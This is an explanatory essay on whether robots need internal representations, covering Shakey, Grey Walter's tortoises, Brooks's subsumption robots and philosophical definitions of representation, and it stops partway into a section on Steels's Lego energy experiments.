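# Do Robots Need Internal Representations for Skilled Movement and for Higher Cognition?

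## The two-part claim and where it came from

Roboticists and philosophers have argued since the late 1980s about whether a robot needs internal representations, which are states inside it that stand in for something else and guide its behaviour towards that thing. One well-known answer, which the computer scientist Luc Steels stated in this form in *Intelligence with Representation* (2003), is that much skilled movement needs no symbolic representations but higher cognition does need representations. Symbolic representations are explicit tokens, such as words or logical formulas, that a system can store and combine. Higher cognition covers planning, memory of past events, abstract reasoning and language.

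A robot can steer around a chair without an internal representation of it, because the chair is in front of its sensors the whole time. If the chair is on the left, the left sensor picks up a stronger reflection and a simple circuit slows the right wheel, so the robot turns away. Fetching a cup the robot saw yesterday is harder. The cup may be in another room, no current sensor reading shows where it is, and the request arrives in words. Something has to connect yesterday's sighting with today's movement, and the dispute is over what that something must be.

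### Shakey and the sense-model-plan-act design

From the 1960s, the main school of artificial intelligence was symbolic. Its programmers wrote knowledge as logical statements, which their programs combined to solve problems. A robot of this school senses its surroundings, updates an internal model of them, searches the model for a series of actions that would reach the goal, carries out those actions, and repeats the cycle. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks (1991) named this the sense-model-plan-act framework, and he became its best-known critic.

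The standard example is Shakey, a robot that the Stanford Research Institute in California developed between 1966 and 1972. It was a rack of electronics on wheels, with a television camera, a range-finder and whisker-like touch sensors. A large stationary computer controlled it by radio. Nils Nilsson (1984), in *Shakey the Robot*, called its model of the world the "heart" of the software. The model was a list of statements in predicate calculus, a formal language of logic. Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017), in *Shakey*, reproduce a few of them, which mean that the robot is at (6.2, 10), door d1 is open, object o1 is a box, and o1 is in room r2. All the robot's other programs could read and change the list.

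Planning took place entirely on the list. For each action, a planning program called STRIPS recorded what must be true beforehand, which statements the action would make unreliable and which it would make true. To go through a door, for instance, the robot had to be next to the door, the door had to join its room to another, and nothing could be blocking the way. STRIPS then removed the statement that the robot was in the first room and added that it was in the second. It looked for a sequence of such changes that would end with the goal statement on the list, and the robot began to move only after it had found one.

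Nilsson includes the script of a planned experiment, with the results the team expected. An operator types an order to block a certain doorway with box 2. STRIPS produces a five-step plan: go to a door, go through it, go to a second door, go through that, and push the box in front of a third. While the robot is on its way, the experimenters put a box that is not in its model in front of the second door. A camera routine detects that the path is blocked, a second routine measures the obstacle and adds it to the model as box 3, and the program that supervises the plan finds another route, through a room the robot cannot see from where it stands. The model is useful for this last step because a robot with only its current camera image would have no reason to prefer one route over another.

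Shakey had a couple of built-in reflexes that bypassed the model. One stopped it from moving while a whisker was touching something, unless a program overrode the reflex. The model also had to be corrected repeatedly because the robot's wheels slipped. The software kept an estimate of how wrong the robot's recorded position might be and raised it after every movement. When the estimate passed a limit, Shakey photographed a landmark such as a door jamb and used the picture to correct the recorded position.

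All this worked in a place that the project's own reports described as "real, but contrived". The team painted the blocks so that the camera could pick out their edges, fitted dark baseboards to mark where the walls met the floor, and kept the lighting even. Almost nothing moved except the robot. According to Brooks, an experimenter would sometimes secretly move a block, but usually only once in a run of many hours. Even so, Shakey and similar robots of the period ran "excruciatingly slowly". Most of their computing time went to perception and building the model, and relatively little to planning and acting. Edward Feigenbaum, a contributor to the history by Kuipers and colleagues, guesses that Shakey travelled less than a kilometre in its working life.

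Steels reports two complaints that turned behaviour-based roboticists against representations. The first is that many of the symbols in these systems lacked grounding, a link through sensors and motors to the things they represented. A program might reason about boxes, but people had to supply the token "box" and interpret it. Steels grants that Shakey is a partial exception, because its camera routines tied tokens to blocks. Later work on machine vision and robot control showed how hard it was to do this reliably outside a prepared room.

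The second complaint is that a central program working over one global symbolic model is too slow and too brittle for a body that has to react quickly. The Autonomous Land Vehicle, which the US Defense Department's research agency sponsored in the early 1980s, illustrates this. According to Brooks, the first programs built a three-dimensional model of the road ahead and planned a path along it, but they failed because nobody could recover an accurate road model from the camera images. Two teams then dropped the model and had their programs pick out the road in each image and steer to stay on it, and both vehicles drove successfully.

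Some of the complaints are likely to hold up better than others as technology improves. Shakey's second computer had less than a megabyte of main memory, so its slowness is weak evidence about how slow a model must be on a modern computer. Brooks did not expect better computer vision to fix the design, but that was a forecast. The grounding complaint does not depend on speed, because a faster computer would not ground the symbols.

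### The tortoises and the behaviour-based revival

The alternative to Shakey predates it. In 1949 William Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, showed the press two small wheeled robots, Elmer and Elsie, which he called tortoises. *The Design of M. Speculatrix* (Walter, 1953) describes a machine with two receptors (a photocell, and a switch that closed when something pushed the shell), two "nerve cells" (amplifying valves) and two motors, one for driving and one for steering. In the dark, the steering motor kept turning the front wheel and the photocell with it while the driving motor ran at half speed, so the tortoise looped about the room. Moderate light stopped the steering and ran the driving motor at full speed, so the tortoise headed towards the lamp. Very bright light restarted the steering at half speed, and the tortoise swerved away. A knock on the shell made the circuit oscillate,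 so the robot alternately pushed and turned until it came free.

The robot tortoises had no internal map or list of objects, yet they could find their way past obstacles to a lamp. Owen Holland, in *The first biologically inspired robots*, calls them the first behaviour-based robots, though he is wary of some of the grander descriptions. In the surviving photographs, the tortoises carry candles to trace their paths. The candles were bright enough to attract a tortoise, so two tortoises that appear to be responding to each other's headlamps may be at least partly responding to the candles.

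For almost thirty years most scientists dismissed the machines as toys. In *Grey Walter's Anticipatory Tortoises*, Margaret Boden attributes this partly to the excited press coverage and to Walter's failure to write a full account of the theory. The idea came back in the late 1980s as behaviour-based robotics, which builds a robot from many simple sensor-to-motor behaviours running in parallel, with no central world model. Brooks led the work at MIT. Steels began in Brussels around 1990 by rebuilding Walter's experiment with Lego parts.

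### What Steels claimed

By 2003, Steels was writing as an insider. He credited the behaviour-based approach with many physical robots that ran in real time on fairly simple hardware and software. He argued that symbolic representations "might indeed not be needed for many aspects" of skill in sensing and moving, but that they become "a crucial issue" once robots have to progress from such skill to higher cognition.

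The claim is worded more carefully than most summaries of it. "Might" and "many aspects" allow for skills that do need symbols. The first half concerns only representations "common in symbolic AI systems", such as Shakey's list, so it is compatible with a skilled robot having other kinds of useful internal states. Steels's own robots had internal variables that tracked, for example, how badly they needed to recharge.

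On the second half of the claim, Steels admitted that "no real progress has been made on this front", which he found unsurprising because leading behaviour-based roboticists had argued against representations. He wrote that the approach had failed to address conversation in natural language and episodic memory, the memory of particular past events. Remembering yesterday's cup is an example of episodic memory. Planning and thinking had also stayed with symbolic AI so far.

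The admission shows that robots without representations had not reached higher cognition after about fifteen years of work, but not that they never could. Steels also offers a positive reason, from child development, to think that higher cognition needs representations. Drawing, pretend play and language appear at roughly the same age in children, and a child who has trouble with one tends to have trouble with the others. He takes this to suggest that people first make external representations, physical things such as words and pictures that stand for something, and later turn them inward as silent speech and mental images. His experiments with robots that invent a shared vocabulary explore the first of these steps. The evidence from children is suggestive, but it concerns human development, and robots might reach higher cognition in another way.

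### Some basic concepts

A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action from what it has sensed. "Walk on green, wait on red" is a policy for crossing the road. Kuipers and colleagues reproduce another, the table Shakey used to go through a door. The program went down a list of conditions, acted on the first that held, and then started again from the top. The list was: if in front of an open door, go through; if near an open door, line up with it; if near a door of unknown status, take a picture; if the door is closed, report failure; otherwise, drive to the door.

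Control is *reactive* when the current sensor readings alone determine the next action. With o<sub>t</sub> for the readings at time t and a<sub>t</sub> for the action, a reactive policy has the form a<sub>t</sub> = π(o<sub>t</sub>), while a policy in general can depend on the whole history, a<sub>t</sub> = π(o<sub>1</sub>, …, o<sub>t</sub>). The pedestrian who looks only at the light is reactive. A driver who slows down because of a roadworks sign a kilometre back is not, because the road ahead looks the same as it would have without the sign. Shakey is not reactive either when it looks up in its door table whether a door is open.

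The roadworks are an example of *hidden state*, meaning a fact about the body or surroundings that matters for action but that current sensor readings do not reveal. Other examples are the weight of a closed suitcase before anyone lifts it and the location of a cup put down yesterday. Hidden state is a problem for reactive control because two situations that produce the same sensor readings may call for different actions, and a reactive policy has to treat them alike. Even very simple machines face this problem. Once a tortoise has backed away from a table leg, nothing touches its shell, but the leg is still there. Walter designed the circuit to keep oscillating for a moment after contact ended, to make sure the tortoise got clear. So even the tortoise was not, strictly speaking, purely reactive. Whether a charge lingering in a circuit counts as a "representation" depends on the definition.

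A *neural network* is a program made of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on a signal that depends on the total. To train a network to tell ripe fruit from unripe, engineers show it pictures, compare its outputs with the correct answers, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. Back-propagation, the standard method, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error. In 1991 Brooks found it slow and inconvenient for robots, but networks trained this way now control many of the most capable robots. If signals run only forwards from input to output, and the network receives only current sensor readings, it can serve only as a reactive policy. If some connections loop back, earlier activity can affect later activity, so the network can keep track of hidden state.

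*Reinforcement learning* is learning by trial and error from a reward, a number that is higher when things go better. Nobody can tell a child which muscles to tense to stay on a bicycle, but the child notices when they ride ten metres without falling, and does more of what they did on that ride. A robot's reward may be based on how far it walks without falling. The learning program adjusts the policy, which is often a neural network, to increase the total reward over time.

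These methods change what the argument is about. Programmers chose the form of Shakey's model, so anyone could read it. A network that learns to walk by trial and error isn't given a model, but learning may still produce one, spread over thousands of weights and signals, and researchers have to search the network to find out.

### What would count against each half

The first half of the claim is only about "many aspects" of skill, so a single task that robots cannot do without explicit symbols would not refute it. This half would be false if robots without explicit symbols kept failing at a broad range of ordinary skills, such as walking over rough ground, grasping and catching, while robots with them succeeded. A proof that no agent can perform such skills well without symbols would also refute it.

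A bolder version of the first half is that skilled movement needs no internal representation at all, symbolic or otherwise, and this is easier to test. Experimenters might find that a walking robot has an internal state that stands for something its sensors are not currently picking up, such as a step already out of view, and that the robot stumbles when they disturb that state. This would be evidence against the bolder version for that robot, and the evidence would be stronger if the same were true of every robot that masters the skill. It would still be compatible with Steels's version, as long as the state is nothing like a stored word or formula. Experimenters need to disturb the state because it could match something in the world without the robot using it.

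The second half of the claim can be tested only if "a crucial issue" is replaced with the more precise "necessary", so that it says higher cognition is impossible without representations. A robot would refute this if it planned, recalled particular events or held a conversation with nothing inside it standing in for the absent things concerned. Finding the cup is a fair test if the experimenters rule out help from the surroundings. A robot that found the cup by following chalk marks it had made the day before would show that the stand-in can be outside the robot. That would count against a need for *internal* representation in this task, but hardly against Steels, who regarded physical marks and words as representations in the original sense.

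A robot might follow spoken requests using a neural network that contains only graded patterns of activity and no separate tokens. Such a robot would be evidence against the idea that higher cognition needs internal *symbols*, but the patterns might still be representations of another kind. To find out, researchers would have to determine what the patterns stand for and whether the robot's behaviour depends on them.

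## What counts as an internal representation

People can agree on all the wiring in one of Walter's tortoises and still disagree about whether its brief oscillation after bumping into a table leg represented the leg, because they mean different things by "represent".

In *Intro to the Symposium*, their preface to a journal issue on representation in neuroscience and AI, Sprevak and Fallon report "a marked lack of agreement" among specialists about what the term means. They point out that we understand it through everyday things such as maps, signs and written words, and that assumptions about these may not hold for states inside a brain or a machine. Neuroscientists use the term constantly, but according to Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, they are very unsure which findings count as evidence for a representation.

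The philosopher Marco Facchin (2026), in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, distinguishes public, mental and cognitive representations. Public representations are things like utterances, paintings and stop signs, and they include the external representations that interested Steels. Mental representations are the beliefs, desires and imaginings that people know from their own experience. Cognitive representations are content-carrying states inside a system that scientists posit to explain what the system does, though nobody can find them by introspection. The argument about robots concerns cognitive representations. Everyone in it accepts that public representations exist, and it does not depend on whether a robot has beliefs.

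### Information and detectors

The loosest definition in common use, which Egan quotes as a first pass in *How to Think about Mental Content*, is that representations are "mediating states of an intelligent system that carry information". One thing carries information about another if knowing the first would improve your guess about the second. Two examples from *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) are that smoke carries information about fire and thermometers carry information about temperature.

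This kind of information is measurable. Pohl and colleagues imagine an experiment in which a person looks at apples and decides whether to eat them, while researchers record some response *r* in the brain. If *s* is the ripeness of the apple, the sensitivity of the response to ripeness is

sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)

The entropy, H(s), is the uncertainty about ripeness before anyone looks at the response. The mutual information, I(s; r), is how much of that uncertainty the response removes. Suppose half the apples are ripe, which makes H(s) one bit, and a brain cell fires at 90% of the ripe apples and 10% of the unripe ones. Knowing whether the cell fired removes about 0.53 of that bit, so the sensitivity is about 0.53. A cell that fired at every ripe apple and no unripe ones would have a sensitivity of 1.

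Carrying information is too broad a definition of representation, because almost anything that has causes carries information about them. The warmth of Shakey's electronics carried information about how long the robot had been running, but it played no part in how Shakey found its way. The definition also fails to account for error. Representations can be wrong, as when a map shows a bridge that fell down last year. But on the notion of information that the philosopher Fred Dretske developed in 1981, a state carries the information that there is a fire only if there is one, so a state that represented simply by carrying information could never be wrong.

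Dretske therefore also appealed to function, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* recounts. On this definition, a representation is a detector, or tracker, meaning a state that responds reliably to something and was put there by evolution or an engineer because it does. A detector can be wrong, since it may respond when the thing it is meant to detect is absent. For example, certain cells in a frog's retina fire when a small blob moves across their field of view. Biologists call them bug detectors because the frog reacts to their firing in the way that would catch a bug, as Bechtel (1998) explains in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*. The cells misfire if a blowing seed sets them off.

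Bechtel concludes that an internal state is a representation only if it has a user, meaning a further process that relies on the state to function. He borrows the philosopher Ruth Millikan's example of a radiation-leak detector that has given only false alarms, because there has never been a leak. Its alarms still represent leaks, because the people or machines that respond to them treat them as signs of a leak.

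### The Watt governor

The best-known test of these definitions is the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines to keep the flywheel turning at a steady speed. The flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each ending in a metal ball. When the spindle speeds up, the arms swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve, so the engine gets less steam and slows down. If the engine runs too slowly, it gets more steam.

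In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder offered the governor as a landmark for models of cognition and argued that it works without representations. He considered it misleading to say that the angle of the arms represents the speed of the engine, as many people first think, and gave four reasons, all of which Bechtel disputes.

Van Gelder counts something as a representation if describing it that way helps explain how the system works, and he observed that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel replies that these explanations rely on the idea without using the word. The speed of a flywheel cannot move a valve directly, so Watt added arms that turn the speed into an angle, which a linkage can pass on to the valve. Understanding the machine requires seeing that the angle registers the speed.

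Van Gelder also argued that a correlation between angle and speed would not be enough for representation, and that even "correlation" is a poor description because the arms lag behind whenever the speed is changing. Bechtel agrees that correlation is not enough, so he requires a user, here the valve. He treats the lag as a slight misrepresentation, which is to be expected whenever an effect represents its cause.

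Van Gelder thought the deepest reason not to call the angle a representation of the speed was that the two are "at all times both determined by, and determining, each other's behavior". He found this relationship too subtle for the concept of representation. Bechtel sees no reason why a state cannot stand in for something it also influences, and he seems to be right. A driver who watches the speedometer while working the accelerator is in a similar loop, and the needle still represents the car's speed.

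However, Bechtel's definition also covers very simple devices. If the arm angle is a representation, then so is the height of the float in a toilet cistern, and so is the photocell signal that stopped a robot tortoise from turning. Behaviour-based robots would be full of representations, and we could reject the bold claim that skilled movement needs none without running an experiment. Tonneau (2011), in *Metaphor and Truth*, thinks the most likely explanation of the disagreement is that van Gelder and Bechtel had different conceptions of representation. That fits the exchange well, since they hardly disagree about how the engine behaves.

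### Ramsey's objection to detectors

The philosopher William Ramsey would exclude the governor and most other detectors. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), he argued that anyone who calls a state a representation should explain what it does in the system that makes it one. He called this the job description challenge. *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* (Ward, 2026) explains that what the state is about has to matter to how the system uses it. Tonneau repeats Ramsey's comparison with a biologist who reports finding a "pump" in an organism but says that it only absorbs a chemical, which makes it more like a sponge.

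Sprevak (2011), in *Review of Representation Reconsidered*, summarizes Ramsey's argument that detectors are only relays, not representations. A detector responds reliably to one thing and causes another. These two causal links explain everything it does in the system, so adding that it represents its cause explains nothing more. Having the right kind of function doesn't make it a representation either, because a gun's firing pin also has that kind of function. The pin moves whenever someone pulls the trigger, and gunmakers include it for that reason, but nobody would say that it represents the trigger. Ramsey argues that if detectors did count as representations, the claim that cognition involves representations would become the "remarkably boring thesis" that it involves states that specific conditions activate.

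Several philosophers think this conclusion is hasty. Ward mentions Robert Rupert, who denies that a scientific term has to match the everyday notion. Sprevak accepts that the firing pin meets Dretske's conditions without being a representation, but points out that a detector can also be part of a larger model. For example, a cell in the visual cortex that responds to edges contributes to the brain's wider model of its surroundings. The animal succeeds because the cell's activity is a good surrogate for a real edge, so in this case the content helps explain the success.

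Sprevak's reply works only for detectors that feed into something of this sort. In a robot whose left sensor slows its right wheel, nothing else uses the signal, and "relay" seems to describe it completely.

### Inner maps, stand-ins and symbols

An inner map, which philosophers call a structural analogue, is a state in which the relations between parts or values match relations between things in the world. On a street map, for example, places that are close together in the city are close together on the paper.

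Structural matches are easy to find. Sprevak notes that the letters in his car's registration have the same structure as the letters in his dog's name, although neither represents the other. Matching also works in both directions, unlike representation. A picture represents a rabbit, but the rabbit does not represent the picture. Ramsey responds that a matching structure must also be used as a representation to count as one. For example, driftwood that happens to lie in the pattern of a route to a nearby lake is not a map until somebody navigates by it.

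Even with this requirement, the definition includes the governor, because its arm angles come in the same order as the engine's speeds and the valve uses that order. Facchin wonders whether trackers and structural analogues really differ. Defenders of inner maps have therefore added conditions. *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)* (Lee and Calder, 2023) lists four: the structure corresponds to something relevant to the task, the correspondence guides action, the system can use the structure "offline", and the system can detect when the structure is wrong.

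A simple robot built by Christopher Longuet-Higgins illustrates these conditions. Keijzer (2002) quotes a description of it in *Representation in dynamical and embodied cognition*. The robot drives around on a table and rings a bell for its keeper when it reaches an edge, although it has no edge sensor. Its main wheels drive two small wheels, which hold a piece of sandpaper under the baseplate. The paper is the same shape as the table, and the small wheels' position on the paper always matches the robot's position on the table. When a small wheel hits a ridge marking the edge of the paper, a circuit closes and the bell rings.

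The sandpaper works as a map of the table, but it doesn't meet Lee and Calder's condition about error. If the main wheels slipped, the bell would ring in the wrong place and the robot would not detect the mistake. Shakey's model meets the condition because the robot checked its recorded position against landmarks.

In *Robots and Representations*, Bickhard makes error detection the central requirement for representation. A robot might have an internal pointer to the state it should end up in after a certain action. If it ends up in a different state, the pointer was wrong, and the robot itself can detect the error. Bickhard holds that if only an outside observer can detect an internal state's errors, that state is a representation only for the observer.

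Keijzer uses the sandpaper robot to argue that responding to a thing is not enough to represent it. Cognitive scientists, he writes, introduced representations to explain how an agent can act well when its sensors give it too little information. A state that exists only while its object is present does not help explain this.

This is the reason for defining a representation as a stand-in, a state that an agent can use when the thing it is about is absent. John Haugeland gave the standard version in 1991. As Facchin reports it, a system is representational if it meets three conditions:

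1. It coordinates its behaviour with something that is not reliably present.
2. It does this by having something else stand in for the missing thing.
3. The stand-in is part of a general representational scheme.

Facchin objects that the third condition makes the definition circular, because it uses the idea of representation to explain representation. The objection is fair, but it may be possible to reword the condition by defining a scheme as a range of states together with a single rule that pairs each state with a different situation, as each height of a mercury column pairs with a different temperature. Haugeland may have wanted more than this. Even the reworded condition would exclude the tortoise's oscillation, which arguably stood in for the table leg briefly but did not belong to any such range.

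Ward warns that writers mean different things when they call representations "decouplable". Some mean that an agent can respond differently to the same stimulus, which describes the agent as a whole and does not identify any particular state as a representation. Others mean that a state can occur without its object, as when someone imagines a bagel, and this is the sense that matters for stand-ins. Ward proposes that a state that directs action, instead of describing the world, is a representation if it can bring about its outcome through different movements. A state in a monkey's brain that leads to a grasp with whichever fingers suit the object would qualify, but a nerve cell that only makes one muscle contract would not.

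The last definition counts only combinable symbols as representations, like the statements on Shakey's list. Ramsey's chapter *Representation in classical computational theories* describes a machine that receives the token "P", finds "if P then Q" in its memory, and writes "Q". If "P" means that it is raining and "Q" means that I need to drive to work, the machine has gone through the steps of ordinary reasoning. But it responds only to the shapes of the tokens, so it would do the same if "P" meant that the shops were shut. A symbol in this sense can therefore lack grounding.

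### Five hard cases

The table applies the definitions to five cases. The thermostat is the old-fashioned type, in which a metal strip bends as the room cools until it closes a switch and turns on the heating. The step counter belongs to an imaginary animal that walks straight out from its nest while an internal tally rises by one with each step. To get home, the animal turns round and walks until the tally is back at zero. The street map and the sentence are public representations, included for comparison because an internal state would have to work in a similar way to represent as they do.

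| Definition | Thermostat strip | Governor's arm angle | Step counter | Street map | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries information | Yes | Yes, with a lag | Yes | Yes, while accurate | Only if its source is reliable |
| Detector with a function | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, it does not respond to the streets | No |
| Structural analogue in use | No, the switch uses only one threshold | Yes, in one dimension | Yes, in one dimension | Yes | Usually not |
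| Stand-in for something absent | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Combinable symbol | No | No | No | Only its labels | Yes |

Van Gelder would mark every entry for the governor "no". He could have reached that conclusion faster by applying Haugeland's first condition, because the engine turns the spindle the whole time the governor is working. *Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (2020) similarly argues that a governor does not "read" the speed and "compute" its next action offline. Ramsey would accept that the thermostat strip is a detector but deny that this makes it a representation.

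Something can meet the strictest definition without meeting all the looser ones. A sentence, for example, meets the strictest but is usually not a structural analogue, since the order of the words in "the ferry leaves at nine" does not mirror anything about the ferry. A false sentence may also carry no information about its subject.

The step counter is the most relevant case for robots. Its tally is far simpler than Shakey's model and contains nothing like a word or a formula, but the animal cannot sense the nest and uses the tally to get home. The tally counts as a representation if representations are stand-ins, but not if they must be symbols. People who disagree about the definition will still make the same predictions about how the animal walks home.

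### Present, used and needed

Claims about representation also differ in the role they give the state. A claim may be only that information is present in a robot, that the robot uses it, or that the robot needs it.

Researchers often look for information in a neural network with a probe, a small decoder trained to read a given quantity from the network's activity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that a successful probe does not show that the network depends on what the probe finds, which may be "leftover" information from earlier processing. The same can happen in a brain. In the apple experiment of Pohl and colleagues, activity might spill over into a neighbouring area that plays no part in judging apples. Anyone recording there would find information about ripeness that has no effect on what the person eats.

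Researchers can also easily mistake what the information is about. If the red apples in the experiment tend to be the ripe ones, a response to colour will look like a response to ripeness. To tell the two apart, researchers can include apples that are ripe while still green and check whether the response varies with ripeness among apples of the same colour.

To show that an agent uses a state, researchers have to change the state and observe the agent's behaviour. Suppose they could add ten to the animal's tally just as it turned for home. If the animal uses the tally, it should walk ten steps past the nest. An overshoot of exactly ten steps would be hard to explain unless the tally stood for the distance home. Erasing the tally and finding that the animal gets lost would be weaker evidence, because crude damage can disrupt behaviour for many reasons.

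An agent can use a representation that it does not need. A taxi driver who has memorised a city may drive from memory along a route with a signpost at every turn, even though reading the signs would be enough. The signposts therefore do not show that the driver has no memory of the route. Facchin, who rejects cognitive representations altogether, argues that a well-known case for their necessity fails, but adds that this does not show that nobody has them.

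"Needed" can mean needed by a particular robot or by every possible agent. A robot may fail without a certain internal state because of its design, even though a robot with another design would succeed without it. Interfering with one robot can only reveal the first kind of need. Showing that every possible agent needs a representation for some task requires a proof. Without one, the best evidence is that many different designs lacking the representation have failed. The claim that higher cognition requires representations is about every agent, so it needs this stronger support.

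Experiments on robots can test for stand-ins, inner maps and symbols. To find a stand-in, researchers can give a robot a task that depends on hidden state, look for something inside it that tracks that state, and alter it to see whether the robot acts as though the world had changed. Even Brooks could accept a positive result, since he allowed partial models. An inner map should also preserve relations, such as which places are near each other, and the robot's choices should depend on those relations. A system with symbols should have separate tokens that it can put together in new combinations. Experiments cannot settle whether detectors count as representations, since Ramsey and his critics could agree about every measurement and still disagree. Looking for bare information is not much use either, because any robot with working sensors contains it.

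## Acting without a central world model

Brooks argued against central models in *Intelligence without Representation*, which he completed in 1987 and published in 1991. He drew on the mobile robots he had been building at MIT since late 1984. His argument has four steps, and only the third describes something he observed.

Brooks argued that researchers should build intelligence up gradually and, at every stage, have a complete robot that senses and acts in the real world. He expected his robots to cope with ordinary offices, where people walk about and rearrange the furniture. Most researchers at the time worked on one component, such as a planner, and gave it a ready-made description of the scene. Brooks wrote in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) that they were relying on "the vision guys in the white hats down the corridor" to supply such descriptions one day.

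In this approach, each part of the robot is designed to connect sensing to action by itself. Shakey's camera routines, model and planner could do nothing useful separately, whereas a circuit that steers away from obstacles can control a simple robot on its own. Engineers can then improve the robot by adding more circuits of the same kind.

Brooks found that in simple creatures explicit models of the world "simply get in the way", and that using the world as its own model works better. The world is always up to date and contains every detail, so the robot only has to sense it "appropriately and often enough". A central model also needs a perception system that can describe a scene without information about how the description will be used. A monkey trying to reach some bananas needs to know where the boxes are and what is above what, but this description doesn't help it decide whether the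 bananas are rotten.

From this, Brooks argues that representation is "the wrong unit of abstraction" for building the bulk of an intelligent system, though he calls this a hypothesis.

Brooks needs a further premise to get from the observation to the hypothesis, about what most of intelligence consists of, and he takes it from evolution. By his figures, single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, insects 450 million years ago and humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago, while writing is less than 5,000 years old. He infers that language and reasoning are "rather simple" once a creature can move about and sense well enough to survive. But how long something took to evolve is a poor guide to how hard it is to engineer, because natural selection was not directed towards language. Brooks also considers the opposite reading, that symbols were the key invention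 and progress sped up once they had evolved. He replies that robots with symbols had performed worse than robots without them, so his argument from evolution also depends on how the robots performed.

### One robot meets an obstacle

Brooks called his design the subsumption architecture. Each program is a network of small machines, each with a few stored numbers, a timer and a set of states it can switch between. The machines send small numbers to one another along fixed wires, and some wires carry signals from sensors or to motors. Brooks's first robot, Allen, had three layers of these machines. It measured distances by sonar, which times the echo of a sound pulse, and estimated its own movements from how its wheels turned.

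The lowest layer, *avoid*, treats every sonar echo as a push away from whatever caused it. The push weakens with the square of the distance, so the total push is

R = −Σ (k / d<sub>i</sub>²) u<sub>i</sub>

where d<sub>i</sub> is the distance to the source of echo i, u<sub>i</sub> is an arrow of length one pointing towards it, and k sets the strength. If the total is large enough, the robot moves in that direction. A separate reflex stops the robot when it is driving forward and something is right in front of it. With only this layer running, Allen sat in the middle of a room until somebody approached, and then scurried away.

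The second layer, *wander*, picks a random heading every ten seconds or so, adds it to R, and sends on the sum in place of R. The third, *explore*, uses the sonar to find a distant place and replaces the random heading in the sum with a heading towards that place.

Suppose Allen is exploring a corridor with a box ahead, 30 degrees to the right. *Explore* supplies a heading of strength 2 straight down the corridor. Let k be 1, with distances in metres and no echoes from the walls. When the box is two metres away, its push is 0.25 and the combined heading is about 4 degrees to the left of straight ahead. At one metre the push is 1, so if the box is still at the same angle, the robot steers about 24 degrees to the left, although no part of the program records that there is a box. Meanwhile, *explore* uses the wheels to calculate how far the robot has strayed and sends a corrected heading. If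 somebody steps right in front of Allen, the reflex stops it whatever the upper layers are sending.

*Explore* overrides *wander* through a side connection to the wire that carries the random heading. A message on the side connection briefly blocks the wire's usual messages and travels along the wire in their place, and the machine at the other end handles it like any other message. In the version Brooks described in 1990, the block lasts for two ticks of the robot's clock, about 0.08 seconds on most of his robots. *Explore* therefore has to keep sending messages, or *wander* takes over again almost at once. *Avoid* keeps running throughout, because its output goes into every sum.

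Only part of Allen's control is reactive. Brooks describes its top layer as non-reactive because it selects a goal and then heads for it. In 1990 he also used the term "internal representation" loosely, applying it to Allen's scheme of repulsive pushes.

The architecture gets harder to manage as it grows. In *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998), Erann Gat, a roboticist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, quotes a 1991 critique by an engineer named Hartley. Hartley found that upper layers interfered with the inner workings of lower ones, so a small change to the vehicle could mean redesigning the whole controller. Sometimes a lower layer should have overridden a higher one. Hartley also found that two situations could look almost the same to the robot but call for different responses, a problem known as hidden state.

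### Herbert and the other MIT robots

Herbert was the most ambitious of the MIT robots. It was built to wander around offices, take empty drink cans from desks and bring them back to where it had started. Jonathan Connell's *A Colony Architecture for an Artificial Creature* (1989) describes over 40 behaviours running on the robot's 24 processors. A laser scanner picked out can-like shapes, infrared sensors let the robot follow walls and pass through doorways, and a magnetic compass tracked its direction.

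Connell did not let the program keep any internal state for longer than three seconds or let its behaviours send messages to one another. Instead, the behaviours coordinated by sensing the physical effects of one another's actions. For example, the can-finding behaviour drove Herbert until its arm was in front of a can, and the arm's behaviours, which monitored the wheels, began to move the arm when the wheels stopped. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so if a person handed Herbert a can, the robot would retract its arm just as if it had found the can itself.

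Herbert had no map and no memory of its route, and it could not sense its starting point from a distant office. It followed rules such as "when passing through a door southbound, turn left", with one set for the way out and another for the way back. The gap between its fingers determined which set applied, so it did not need to remember whether it had already picked up a can. Connell had carefully designed the second set to undo the first, so the rules already contained some of the information a map would have provided.

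According to Brooks, Herbert found cans reliably in tens of trials, picked them up more than 100 times, navigated for many hours, and did the whole job once. Gat calls Herbert "very unreliable" and writes that there is no record of it ever completing the task flawlessly. The two accounts are compatible if the one full run had some hitches. Brooks blames the hardware, because chips came loose in their sockets at least once every 15 minutes on average. That may well explain why Herbert completed so few runs, but we have no good estimate of how often the design would have succeeded with reliable hardware.

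The other robots did less, but some worked more dependably. Genghis, a six-legged robot weighing a kilogram, walked over rough ground and followed people by their body heat. It had no central record of its position, its posture, or even where each leg was. Brooks's team built its control system by adding layers for standing, walking without any sensing, adjusting to the ground by measuring forces, lifting the feet over obstacles, and so on. They never altered a layer that already worked. Tom and Jerry were two toy cars that chased moving objects without hitting them. Each had four infrared sensors that could detect only whether something was there, and its whole program fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates.

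The smallest robot, Squirt, is the most interesting for the question of representation. It weighed about 50 grams and hid in dark corners. When it heard a sharp noise, it worked out the direction from the difference in arrival time at its two microphones. It then waited for a few minutes of silence before driving that way and looking for a new place to hide. Because the noise was gone by the time Squirt moved, something in the robot must have stored its direction. The stored direction guided Squirt towards where the noise had been, and other stored values would have stood for other directions. This is close to Haugeland's definition of a representation as a stand-in. Squirt is also, as Brooks says, an example of complex behaviour emerging from simple interactions with the world.

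### The energy experiments in Brussels

Steels's reconstruction of Walter's tortoises was a joint project with David McFarland, an Oxford ethologist (a biologist who studies animal behaviour). Their Lego robots lived in an arena with a charging station, which had a lamp on top. Steels describes five basic behaviours:

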